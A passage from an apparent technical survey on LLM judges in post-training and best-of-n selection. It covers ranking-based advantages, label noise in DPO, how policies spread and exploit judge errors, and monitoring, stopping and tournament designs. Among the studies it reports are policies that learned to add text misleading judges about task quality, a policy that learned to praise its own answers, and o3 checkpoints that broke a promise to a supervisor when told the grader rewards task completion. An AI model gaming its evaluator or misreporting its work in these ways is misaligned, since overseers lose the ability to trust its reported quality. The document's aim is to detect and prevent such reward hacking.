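Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, apply the idea to ordinary reward models, which need no comparisons at all. GOPO sorts the scores in a group and replaces the advantages with evenly spaced numbers from 2 to −2. Take four answers with scores of 7.9, 7.8, 7.7 and 1:

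| Score | GRPO advantage | GOPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9 | +0.61 | +2.00 |
| 7.8 | +0.58 | +0.67 |
| 7.7 | +0.54 | −0.67 |
| 1.0 | −1.73 | −2.00 |

GRPO mostly trains the policy to avoid the bad answer. GOPO also trains it to distinguish among the three good ones, which helps if the differences of 0.1 are real and adds noise if they aren't.

In the experiments, GOPO reached GRPO's best validation reward in roughly half the training steps. GPT-5 compared the two policies at equal numbers of steps, and for Qwen3-8B it chose GOPO's summaries 52% to 61% of the time and its chat answers 46% to 59% of the time. With eight answers per prompt, the mean square of GOPO's advantages is 1.71 times that of GRPO's, and Choi and colleagues report that GOPO's policy moves away from the initial policy faster. Some of the speedup may therefore come from larger updates. Running GRPO with its advantages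 multiplied by 1.31 would show how much.

When a judge can't declare a tie, all ranking methods give even eight equally good answers the full range of rewards. If the judge orders them at random, the effect averages out over many groups, but if it slightly prefers longer answers, it sorts them by length, and the policy gets as strong a push towards longer answers as it would towards much better ones. Rankings are safest on prompts where the answers differ in quality, which a developer can check by having the judge rank a few groups twice, shuffling the answers in between.

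### Wrong labels in DPO

DPO doesn't sample new answers or compare answers in groups, so a wrong label stays in the training set. A common precaution is label smoothing, which assumes that each label is wrong with probability ε and trains with the soft label from the previous section, set to p = 1 − ε. For ε = 0.1, training stops widening the implicit score gap g between the two answers when it reaches ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. Without smoothing, training can widen the gap without limit for a pair that appears once in the data, even if its label is wrong.

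Smoothing does not recover what clean labels would have taught. Suppose the data contain many similar pairs and 90% of their labels are right. Ordinary DPO already settles at a gap of 2.20, because the wrong labels pull back. Smoothing with ε = 0.1 counts the noise a second time and lowers the gap to 1.52. The counterpart of the correction for GRPO rewards is

[−(1 − ε) log σ(g) + ε log σ(−g)] / (1 − 2ε)

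which equals the clean loss on average. Its drawback is that the loss for a single pair keeps falling as g grows, so it again rewards the policy for pulling wrongly labelled pairs apart.

Both formulas give every label the same chance of being wrong, which is a poor description of a biased judge. With a position shift of 0.6, the share of wrong labels is:

| Quality gap | Better answer first | Better answer second |
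|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 27% | 55% |
| 3 | 3% | 8% |

If the four cases are equally common, the average error rate is 23%. An ε of 0.23 is far too high for the clear pairs and too low for close pairs with the better answer second. Most labels for those close pairs are wrong, but any ε below 0.5 assumes that each label is more likely right than wrong.

If the developer randomizes the order of the answers, position errors are unrelated to their content. DPO trains on the prompt and the two answers, without the judge's template, so the policy can't learn to exploit position. Length bias is more dangerous because the policy can learn to write longer answers. Suppose the quality gap is 0.4 and the judge adds 1 to the log-odds of the longer answer. The judge is then wrong on 65% of pairs where the better answer is shorter and on 20% where it is longer. The average error rate is 42%, but the errors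 mostly favor the longer answer, so a correction that assumes a single error rate ε for all pairs can't remove the bias.

A small set of trusted labels allows a better correction, which gives each kind of verdict its own soft label. If the longer answer is better half the time, this judge is right in 55% of the cases where it picks the longer answer and 64% of those where it picks the shorter one. Using 0.55 and 0.64 as the soft labels gives more weight to verdicts for the shorter answer, which go against the judge's bias.

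## When the trained model learns the judge's errors

In the earlier example of the confident phrase, the judge accepts 20% of the wrong answers in a fixed set, but 60% of those that open with the phrase. Training therefore teaches the policy to use the phrase. Once every wrong answer opens with it, the judge's false-positive rate in training has risen from 20% to 60%, even though its accuracy on the fixed set hasn't changed.

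Tests on fixed answers can therefore understate the error that matters in training. Pan and colleagues make a similar point about reward models, which have to extrapolate as the policy changes and its answers become less like those in their training data.

### How a rare error becomes common

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, describes how patterns spread in training. For a pattern that an answer either has or lacks, it reduces to

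change in the pattern's share = f(1 − f)(w₁ − w₀)

Here f is the share of answers with the pattern, and w₁ and w₀ are the average factors by which one training step multiplies the probability of answers with and without it. If f is zero, the change is zero, so a policy can't learn to exploit an error it never triggers. But small advantages compound, so if each step multiplies the pattern's odds by 1.1, its share grows from 1% to 50% in about 48 steps and to 99% in another 48. A test set of 200 answers from the starting policy would contain about two with the pattern, so getting both wrong would lower the judge's accuracy by only one percentage point.

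A model can learn a bad habit even when the reward is correct. Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with another person's suggested answer in each prompt, and rewarded only correct answers. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied judges with a known bias by adding 0.5 to the reward of any answer with a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. Their policy, Qwen3-4B, learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478. On both datasets, it started sooner when the feature accompanied good answers more often early in training, as the Price equation would suggest. The researchers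 think the features in the other two settings were too rare for the policy to discover in time.

### Judges that imitate a stronger judge

Real judges make many errors that nobody has listed. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* tests how such errors affect policies trained on a judge's scores. A reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9, and Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned to imitate it from about 164,000 examples. Some of these smaller judges gave a score directly, while others learned from the reference judge's written reasoning and reasoned before scoring. The researchers then trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters on the smaller judges' scores for up to 1,200 steps, and had the reference judge score the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

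Policies trained on judges that did not reason first eventually got close to the maximum reward of 9, while the reference judge's scores for them fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall, and a penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't prevent it either. With 4B and 8B judges that reasoned first, the reference judge's scores kept rising, slowly until around steps 700 to 1,000 and then much faster.

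Agreement with the reference judge on fixed answers did not predict these results. It is on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance:

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the reference judge | Did the reference judge's scores stay high? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | No |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the reference judge's rubrics | 0.897 | No |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the reference judge | 0.859 | Yes |
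| 8B, reasoning learned from the reference judge | 0.893 | Yes |
| 8B, reasoning learned without the reference judge's examples | 0.860 | No |
| 8B, very short reasoning | 0.799 | No |

Training with the 14B rubric judge led to reward hacking, even though that judge had the highest agreement in the table. Training with the 4B reasoning judge, which had lower agreement than either 14B judge, produced policies that the reference judge rated highly. If the goal was a high score from the reference judge, a developer who chose the judge with the highest agreement would have picked the wrong one.

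Those scores were misleading too. The researchers read more than 100 answers from a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained on the 4B reasoning judge. They found that the policy had consistently learned to add text that misled the judge about what the task required and how good the answer was, instead of doing the task well. The judge's prompt already included an instruction to give very poor scores to answers crafted to win high ones. The researchers tried several stricter versions, but the added text still misled the reference judge.

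The trick also worked on a public benchmark. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares answers in pairs, the policy scored 89.6%, just above DeepSeek-R1 and below OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. A policy trained with a pairwise reasoning judge scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to o3 on both. The other two starting models did not do as well on the benchmark when trained with the pointwise judges, so not every policy will learn a trick this effective.

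### Checking one judge with another

A developer who looked only at scores would have considered the Llama policy a great success. The scores may have been misleading partly because the reference judge was not independent of the training judges, which had learned from its reasoning and could have picked up its weaknesses. Consistent with this explanation, policies trained with judges that learned to reason without the reference judge's examples did not fool it.

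The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. GPT-4.1 came from a different developer than the Qwen3 judges, used a different prompt and compared answers in pairs, so even judges that differ in all these ways can share errors.

Wang and colleagues found a milder case in their experiments with artificial biases. A policy that had learned to praise its own answers scored 23.7 on an instruction-following benchmark, against 33.3 for a policy trained without the bias. This large gap did not appear on Arena-Hard, which uses an LLM judge. The self-praising policy scored higher there, 10.5 to 8.5.

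A second judge is better at detecting failure than at confirming success. If the training reward rises while the second judge's scores fall, the policy is probably exploiting the first judge. If both rise, the policy may have improved, or it may have found an error that both judges make. Telling these cases apart requires reading the answers or checking them without an LLM judge.

### Predicting which error a policy will exploit

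Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, asked whether a developer can identify the dangerous errors before training. Their predictor is exposure, the expected number of answers per training step that earn a reward through a given pattern:

exposure = answers per step × share with the pattern × false-positive rate for the pattern

In one run with 256 answers per step, the policy exploited one pattern from step 60 and never took up another, even though the judge accepted the first 61% of the time and the second 90%. The starting policy produced the first pattern in 2.13% of its answers and the second in only 0.59%. Their exposures, meaning the expected number of accepted answers with each pattern per step, were therefore 3.3 and 1.4.

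Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO for 300 steps on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The judge decided whether the policy's answer matched the correct one, while a hidden rule-based check recorded whether it actually did. The researchers tracked 14 kinds of empty answers, such as stray symbols or bare claims to be correct, that contain no mathematical work but that some judges accept. The original model almost never wrote them (19 times in 174,760 answers), so the researchers added each kind to the fine-tuning data at a rate of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4%, and varied the rates between runs.

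There were 36 main runs with seven judges, including three control runs without added patterns. The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of them. In the table, the last column is the chance that an exploited pattern ranks above an unexploited one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It covers the 24 runs with the four main judges:

| Predictor | Ranked the first exploited pattern highest | Chance of correct ranking |
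|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 runs | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Share in the starting policy alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | | 0.379 |

The false-positive rate alone does nearly as well as exposure in the last column because the judges rarely accepted most of the patterns. Exposure is more useful for predicting which of several accepted patterns will appear first. The low figure for accuracy comes from only four judges, so it doesn't show that accurate judges are more likely to be exploited, but accuracy clearly didn't protect them. One judge with an accuracy of 0.979 was exploited in all three of its runs on hard prompts, while the less accurate model it was built from (0.933) was exploited in one.

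No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 was the first to take off in the main runs. Above that level, the time to exploitation was roughly inversely proportional to the exposure. The fitted formula gives about step 138 for an exposure of 2 and step 67 for an exposure of 4. This makes sense if a pattern must be rewarded a certain number of times before it spreads, and the successful patterns had each been rewarded a few hundred times.

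All the exploitation happened on hard prompts, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. GRPO rewards a pattern only if the judge accepts it more often than the average answer in the group. If the judge accepts a pattern 60% of the time, the pattern's average advantage on hard prompts, where the judge accepts about 20% of all answers, is (0.6 − 0.2)/√(0.2 × 0.8) = +1.0. On easy prompts, where the judge accepts about 64%, the advantage is −0.08, so training slightly discourages the pattern. The hard and easy problems also came from different sources, which may explain part of the difference.

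Exposure is little help in predicting what happens after the first pattern spreads. In several runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more often later replaced the first one. Fixing one error may also delay exploitation only briefly. When the researchers repeated two runs with a rule that rejected the pattern exploited first, the policy exploited another one just 10 or 20 steps later than in the original runs.

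The evidence comes from one small policy, checkable mathematics and patterns the researchers added themselves. In the main runs, the added examples made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data. Six further runs, in which only two patterns together made up 3% to 3.8% of the data, gave the same result, and exposure identified the right pattern each time. But the researchers had a list of all these patterns before training, whereas nobody had listed the Llama policy's trick, which took hundreds of steps to appear.

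### What to measure before training

A developer can still use exposure as a first screen:

1. Sample several thousand answers from the starting policy, mostly on prompts it finds hard.
2. Have people, or a rule where one exists, check the answers that the judge rates highest, and note what the overrated ones have in common.
3. Add known tricks from published work to the list, and test how often the judge accepts bad answers that use them.
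4. Multiply each pattern's share by its false-positive rate and by the number of answers per step.
5. Compare the false-positive rate with the judge's average acceptance rate on the same prompts.

Suppose a pattern occurs in 40 of 4,000 answers and the judge accepts it 70% of the time. With 256 answers per step, its exposure is 1.8, just below 1.92, the lowest level at which Lyu and colleagues saw a pattern take off first. With 1,024 answers per step, its exposure is 7.2. The 1.92 figure isn't a safe limit for other models or longer runs, but ranking patterns by exposure shows which errors to fix first. If a pattern doesn't occur in 4,000 answers, its true share is probably below 0.075%, which is reassuring for a short run but much less so for a long one.

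For judges that give scores, the average unearned reward could replace the false-positive rate, but the experiments covered only judges that accept or reject.

### What to watch during training

The basic check is to score the policy's responses to the same held-out prompts at regular intervals, using both the training judge and a more trustworthy evaluator. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) did this every 25 steps in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, for a 7B policy trained on medical and scientific questions. The training judge was either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, and the more trustworthy evaluator was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

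A three-member panel assessed the rubric criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met since the previous check. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share that all three members rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. The trend is more informative than the level, because a judge's random errors also show up as newly met criteria.

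The policy's results on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, support the panel's view. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B, the score was still rising at the end.

The stronger judge had a different problem. The panel preferred the trained medical policy to the original model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less concise, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, so the policy could get a higher reward by adding material. An independent check should therefore use broader criteria than the training judge does, as well as a different model.

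*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a similar check every 20 steps, using a stronger judge from another model family. That judge's scores rose and then declined while the training judge's kept improving. A constant bias in the second judge couldn't cause this decline, because it would shift all its scores by the same amount. But the second judge's errors may change along with the policy, as they did for the Llama policy, so the developer also needs to read some answers at every check. It's best to start with the highest-scoring answers, especially after a sudden jump in reward.

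Beyond specific tricks, a policy may also learn to do whatever it believes the judge rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested several checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on invented documents about what the grader rewards and what others, such as the developer, prefer. In one test, the model had to break a promise to its supervisor to complete a task. A late checkpoint did so 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewards completing the task, and 9% when they said it rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across a set of coding tests, later checkpoints also tended to side more with the grader over users or the developer. The study isn't specific to LLM judges, but it suggests that good behaviour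 under a judge may depend on what the policy believes the judge rewards. The researchers' post about the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), recommends testing for this during training instead of waiting until deployment.

### When to stop

Training reward is not a useful guide to when to stop training. In all of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, it peaked at or near the final step, even when the panel's scores had peaked long before. The developer should save the policy at every check, stop once the independent score has clearly fallen from its peak, and return to the best saved version.

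The fewer the prompts, the larger a fall in the independent score must be to be distinguishable from noise. Suppose the difference between two model versions' scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 across prompts. With 300 prompts, the average difference has a standard error of 0.2/√300, or about 0.012. A fall of 0.01 could easily be noise, while a fall of 0.03 at two checks in a row is a good reason to stop training. If the independent score stays flat while training reward rises, more human checks are a better next step than more training.

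Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal that needs no second judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the developer measures how much the probability it assigns to those answers drops when the rubric is removed. This gap narrows as the policy learns to follow the rubric unprompted. With the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing in the middle of training, and in every run it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak. Adding this measurement to the panel takes few resources, but it can't detect whether the rubric itself rewards the wrong things.

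If people reading the answers find a trick, the developer should stop training immediately, whatever the scores are. The developer should then correct the judge and resume training from a checkpoint saved before the trick spread, because a policy that often uses the trick will quickly exploit any form of it that the new judge still accepts. The corrected judge also needs a new exposure audit, since the policy may soon start exploiting another error.

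## Picking the best of several answers with a noisy judge

A developer can also use a judge without training the policy, as in best-of-n selection. The policy then can't learn to exploit the judge. But the judge picks an answer for each prompt separately, so its errors don't average out over many prompts as they do when a developer compares whole systems.

### How a judge can correlate well and choose badly

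Landesberg tested best-of-4 selection on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Three answers came from Llama-3.3-70B, one of them with a different system prompt, and the fourth came from Llama-405B. GPT-5 scored each answer separately from 0 to 100. Across all the answers, its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47, a level many teams would accept.

To see what the judge's choices were worth, Landesberg calculated recovery, the share of the possible gain that the judge captures:

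recovery = (quality of the judge's pick − average quality) / (quality of the best answer − average quality)

Recovery is 0% for random picks and 100% for perfect picks. GPT-5 had a recovery of 21.0% and found the best answer on 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% for random picks.

A small set of invented scores shows how this can happen:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, reference | 9 | 8 | 7 |
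| Easy prompt, judge | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Hard prompt, reference | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Hard prompt, judge | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Over all six answers, the correlation is 0.93, because the judge scores the easy prompt's answers higher, and they are in fact better. But it picks B for both prompts, and B is only as good as the average answer, so the judge's recovery is zero. Subtracting each prompt's average from its scores leaves only the differences within prompts, and the correlation between those differences is also zero.

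In Landesberg's data, the correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores was 0.47 overall and 0.27 within prompts. Differences between prompts made up 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% of the variance in the judge's scores. These figures imply that differences between prompts contributed about 0.41 of the overall correlation, and differences within prompts about 0.06. A judge that ordered the answers to each prompt at random could still have had an overall correlation of about 0.41.

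Calibration can widen the gap between overall correlation and recovery. When Landesberg adjusted the scores of five judges without changing their order, the correlation rose by about 23% on average, while recovery barely changed.

The overall correlation is still of some use for comparing judges on the same answers. These are the results for the five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
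|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The overall correlation ranks the judges correctly here, but a developer can't use it to predict how much a judge will gain on a different set of answers. Adding a deliberately bad answer to each prompt in the main study raised GPT-5's overall correlation to 0.82 and its recovery to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at separating the good answers. In a pilot where all four answers came from one model, as they usually do in practice, GPT-4.1-mini had an overall correlation of 0.70 but a recovery of only 2.2%. The pilot had just 24 prompts, so the recovery figure is very uncertain.

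### Ties, and what pairwise judging recovers

Part of the loss came from ties. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and two answers to the same prompt got equal scores in 66.5% of pairs. Landesberg therefore had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs in both ways, once from separate scores and once by comparing the two answers directly:

| Method | Ties | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 59.8% | 21.1% |
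| Pairwise | 3.9% | 61.2% |

On the 3,662 pairs where the scores tied but the reference favored one answer, the direct comparison almost always picked a winner, and it was right 78.5% of the time. So the judge could often tell the answers apart even when it had given them the same score.

A finer scale probably wouldn't have solved this. In a simulation, rounding continuous scores to 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%. The bigger problem seems to be that the judge reuses a few numbers. Averaging five scores per answer raised selection accuracy from 48.4% to 51.4% in a 500-prompt test. Rescoring only the top two answers, and only when their scores were close, kept nearly all of that gain and took 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

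The advantage of pairwise judging was smaller with four answers. On 3,741 prompts, ranking the answers by their wins gave a recovery of 51.3%, against 20.7% for scores. Even this result is tentative, because Landesberg reused existing comparisons, and only about one prompt had all six pairs. Stricter audits then compared every pair, and pairwise judging did worse than scoring:

| Judge | Prompts | Scores, 4 calls | All pairs, 6 calls | Four of the six pairs |
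|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

Comparing all pairs also used more than twice as many tokens.

Several things could explain the reversal. The 7,000 pairs included 500 with a deliberately bad answer, which made the task easier. Pairwise accuracy also ranged from 66.3% for small quality gaps to 94.1% for large ones, and finding the best of four answers often depends on separating the two closest. A wrong verdict is worse than a tie, because a tie leaves an even chance of picking the better answer.

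Chance may also explain much of the difference. The 95% interval for recovery was about ±2.2 points with 5,000 prompts. An interval's width usually shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so it would be about ±16 points with 100 prompts and ±25 with 40. Using the same prompts for both methods makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but differences of 11 to 14 points are still weak evidence that pairwise judging is worse. They do show that a developer can't count on the large gain from the matched pairs.

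### What more answers add

If scores and quality both follow a normal distribution and there are no ties, recovery equals the correlation within prompts for any number of answers. Landesberg's judge would then have reached 27% recovery instead of 21.0%. The best of four answers is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 40 is 2.16 above it. The possible gain therefore roughly doubles, and the judge's gain should too.

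Zhang and colleagues found a similar result when they used their judges to select answers. The average gain over a single answer rose from 7.8 points with four answers to 17.2 with 40, and selection helped in all 32 settings. Their judges used detailed rubrics for each question, which probably made good answers easier to recognize than in Landesberg's study.

A larger n also makes it more likely that at least one answer gets a high score it doesn't deserve. Suppose 1% of answers contain a trick that always earns the top score. A set of four answers will include at least one of these 4% of the time, and a set of 40 will 33% of the time.

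### Knockouts, all pairs and a fixed reference

A developer using pairwise verdicts has to decide which answers to compare. A knockout pairs the answers, keeps the winners and repeats until one is left, so eight answers need seven comparisons over three rounds. If the number of answers is odd, one advances without a match, as *Knockout LLM Assessment* (2025) describes. The developer can instead compare all pairs and pick the answer with the most wins, or compare each answer with a fixed reference.

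Suppose one of eight answers is the best and beats each of the others in 75% of comparisons. It then wins three rounds with probability 0.75³, or 42%. If the other seven answers are equally good, and also as good as the reference, the designs compare as follows:

| Design | Comparisons | Chance of picking the best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 0 | 12.5% |
| Fixed reference | 8 | 19% |
| Knockout | 7 | 42% |
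| Knockout, majority of three calls per match | 21 | 60% if errors are random, 42% if systematic |
| All pairs | 28 | about 54% |

The fixed reference does badly because the judge only returns wins and losses, so about half the answers tie for first place. Scores or probabilities would break some of these ties.

If the 25% error rate is random noise, the majority of three calls is right about 84% of the time, and the best answer wins three such comparisons in a row about 60% of the time (0.84³). Repeating calls doesn't correct systematic errors. Comparing all pairs helps with both kinds of error, provided the judge's mistakes differ from pair to pair, because the best answer can lose once and still finish first.

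Real judges make both kinds of error. If a judge gets the same 10% of pairs wrong on every call and is right 83.3% of the time on the rest, a single call is again right 75% of the time. Taking the majority of five calls per match then raises the best answer's chance of winning the knockout from 42% to 65%, but more calls cannot raise it above 73%.

Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking*, measured how repeated calls affect accuracy with three models on five datasets. Accuracy stopped improving after about 24 calls per pair, 12 in each order. They also confirmed that the position a judge favours can change from pair to pair within one dataset.

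On nearly all pairs, the judge gave the same verdict in all 12 calls for at least one of the two answer orders. Vardasbi and colleagues used this to save calls. Their method judges the pair once in each order and stops if the verdicts agree. Otherwise, it repeats both orders until one answer is ahead. It made about five calls per pair, 81% fewer than always making 24, with practically the same accuracy.

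### Asking different questions instead of repeating one

If repeated calls to the judge share their errors, varying the prompt may help. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, Guan and Du (2026) ran knockouts among eight answers and decided each match by five votes. Each vote came from a prompt about a different aspect, such as logical soundness or domain knowledge. The judge compared the two answers in both orders, and if its verdicts disagreed, the method assigned that vote at random.

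For answers written by GPT-5.2 and judged by GPT-5-mini, the accuracy of the selected answers was:

| Method | AIME | HMMT | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, no judge | 66.0% | 26.9% | 12.0% |
| Knockout, one general question | 66.7% | 28.0% | 10.3% |
| Knockout, the same question five times | 69.3% | 31.2% | 11.0% |
| Approval of single answers on five aspects | 78.0% | 36.6% | 12.7% |
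| Knockout, five aspects | 82.7% | 39.8% | 15.0% |

AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions, and Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many fields. Repeating the general question added one to three points, while asking about five aspects added much more. Asking about the aspects worked well even without comparing answers, so most of the improvement over the general knockout came from varying the questions. When Gemini 3.1 Pro generated the answers and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash judged them, the general knockout did worse than taking the most common answer on all three tests, even with five calls per match.

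The five-aspect majority chose the correct answer in 78% to 92% of matches between a correct and an incorrect one. The starting pairings made little difference, because most problems had several correct answers and losing one early did no harm. The main drawback is that the knockout can use about four times as many input tokens as approving answers one at a time.

The choice of pairings matters more when the developer needs a full ranking. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a travel-planning agent on rankings of eight attempts per task. The agent's average win rate was 32.9% when the rankings came from comparing all 28 pairs, 27.8% when they came from comparisons with a fixed reference, and 32.5% when they came from a seeded knockout, which used only 14 comparisons. The knockout first compared seven attempts with a reference attempt to get a rough order, then paired the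 strongest with the weakest so that good attempts wouldn't meet early.

Two other designs save comparisons. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) compares each new answer with the best, median and worst so far, which takes 18 comparisons for eight answers. On questions with a definite final answer, the knockout in *Joint Consistency* (2026) compares only solutions that reach different answers.

### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

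When pairwise verdicts form a cycle, a knockout still returns a winner, but the winner depends on the pairings. In a cycle of three, the answer that skips the first round always wins. Comparing all pairs gives each answer one win, so the cycle shows up as a three-way tie.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often a judge's preferences form a cycle on AlpacaEval, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. They compared answers from three models at a time and averaged the judge's preferences over both presentation orders. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed a cycle on 4.0% of instructions when the three models clearly differed in strength, and on 8.5% when they were similar. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23% in every case. Coin flips would produce cycles 25% of the time, so the weaker judge was close to guessing.

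Some cycles come from noise alone. Suppose A is better than B by 0.4 on the log-odds scale, and B is better than C by the same amount. A judge that follows the Bradley–Terry model and makes one independent call per pair will produce a cycle 22% of the time, even though the answers have a clear order. More calls per pair would remove these cycles.

Noise can't explain all the cycles that Xu and colleagues found. Cycles were much more common when at least one of the three verdicts changed with the order of the answers, which points to position bias. But GPT-4-Turbo also produced some cycles when all three verdicts were stable. It may have used different criteria for different pairs, for example preferring A to B for accuracy and B to C for detail.

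Compared with using a random order, averaging both orders reduced cycles by 17% to 44% for GPT-4-Turbo but increased them slightly for GPT-3.5-Turbo. A checklist of criteria reduced cycles slightly, while allowing ties or asking for step-by-step reasoning increased them. *ELSPR* (2025) also describes the improvement from rewriting the judge's prompt as limited.

The cycle rate is useful for deciding whether a knockout tournament is safe, but it doesn't measure accuracy, because a judge that always prefers the longer answer never produces a cycle, even when the longer answer is worse.

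### Searching with a judge

A judge can also guide a search while the policy is still writing an answer. In beam search, the policy writes several continuations, the judge scores the unfinished answers, and the policy continues only those with the highest scores. Zhang and colleagues found this less dependable than choosing among finished answers. With four continuations per step, Llama-3.1-8B's score on scientific questions fell from 55.1 without search to 40.5 or 45.7, depending on the judge. With 20 continuations, it was still slightly below 55.1. On medical questions, searching with 20 continuations raised the same model's score from 52.2 to at least 60.4. The judge has less evidence when it scores an unfinished answer, and the search can't recover a good answer that it discarded early.

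Developers also search for better instructions to give a model. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) does this without labelled data. In each duel, the model follows two instructions separately on the same input, and a judge picks the better output. An instruction beats an opponent if it wins more than half of their duels, and the goal is to find the instruction that beats the most opponents.

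Testing every pair would be expensive, so the method, PDO, chooses the duels as it goes:

1. It picks an instruction that could still plausibly beat the most opponents, given the results so far.
2. From the opponents that this instruction hasn't clearly beaten, it picks one that looks likely to win.
3. The judge compares their outputs on a batch of inputs, and PDO updates the win counts.
4. Every few rounds, PDO adds a rewritten version of the current leader.

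The first two steps use random draws that reflect how uncertain each result is. If one instruction has won 7 of 10 duels against another, a draw has an 11% chance of putting the loser ahead. An instruction that lost early duels through bad luck can therefore be tried again, while clearly weak ones take up few judge calls.

With Llama-3.3-70B as the judge, PDO had the highest accuracy of the label-free methods on 13 of 16 reasoning tasks. On questions with numeric answers, PDO took five rounds to find an instruction as good as the one random pairings found in 15. The same judge guided the search and scored these question-answering results, but four other judges also rated PDO's outputs higher when Wu and colleagues compared it with its closest competitor on one set of questions.

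PDO did worse than that competitor on a geometry task, where the judge picked the correct answer only 59% of the time when two outputs disagreed. With a perfect judge, PDO would have found the best of 20 instructions by the fourth round, but with the real judge its leading instruction stayed between sixth and eighth place. Random errors should cancel out over many inputs, so this lack of progress suggests that the judge consistently favoured some of the weaker instructions. PDO overtook the competitor when the judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was right 87% of the time on the same task. A developer can use an expensive judge because it is needed only during the search, and a cheaper model can then run the chosen instruction.

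### What to report before relying on a judge

A test of a judge for selection should use several answers per prompt from the model that will write them in practice, without obviously bad answers added. The report should include:

- **Recovery and top-pick accuracy**, with intervals. If the spread is similar to that in Landesberg's main study, 500 prompts give recovery to within about ±7 points.
- **The correlation within prompts**, next to the overall correlation. Landesberg suggests that best-of-4 selection becomes worthwhile at around 0.4, but this is a rough guide from one dataset.
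- **How often answers tie for first place**, and how the developer breaks those ties.
- **Disagreement between orders and the rate of cycles**, if the judge compares pairs.
- **Results for selection without a judge**, such as a random pick, the longest answer or, where it applies, the most common answer.
- **Calls and tokens per selected answer**, so that a more expensive design competes against a simpler one with the same budget.

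The developer should also report recovery for each value of n being considered, and have people read some of the winning answers at the largest n, where rare answers that the judge overrates are most likely to appear.

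## Comparing systems when the judge makes mistakes

When a developer compares systems over many prompts, random judge errors rarely change the winner, but they make its lead look smaller. Biased errors can create a lead that doesn't exist. If two systems answer the same 1,000 prompts and the judge prefers system A's answer on 58% of them, the developer needs to estimate how often people would have preferred A, and how uncertain that estimate is, before reporting that A is better.

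### Correcting a win rate for known error rates

Two numbers describe the judge's mistakes. Its sensitivity is the probability that it picks A when people prefer A, and its specificity is the probability that it picks B when people prefer B. The judge therefore picks A at this rate:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

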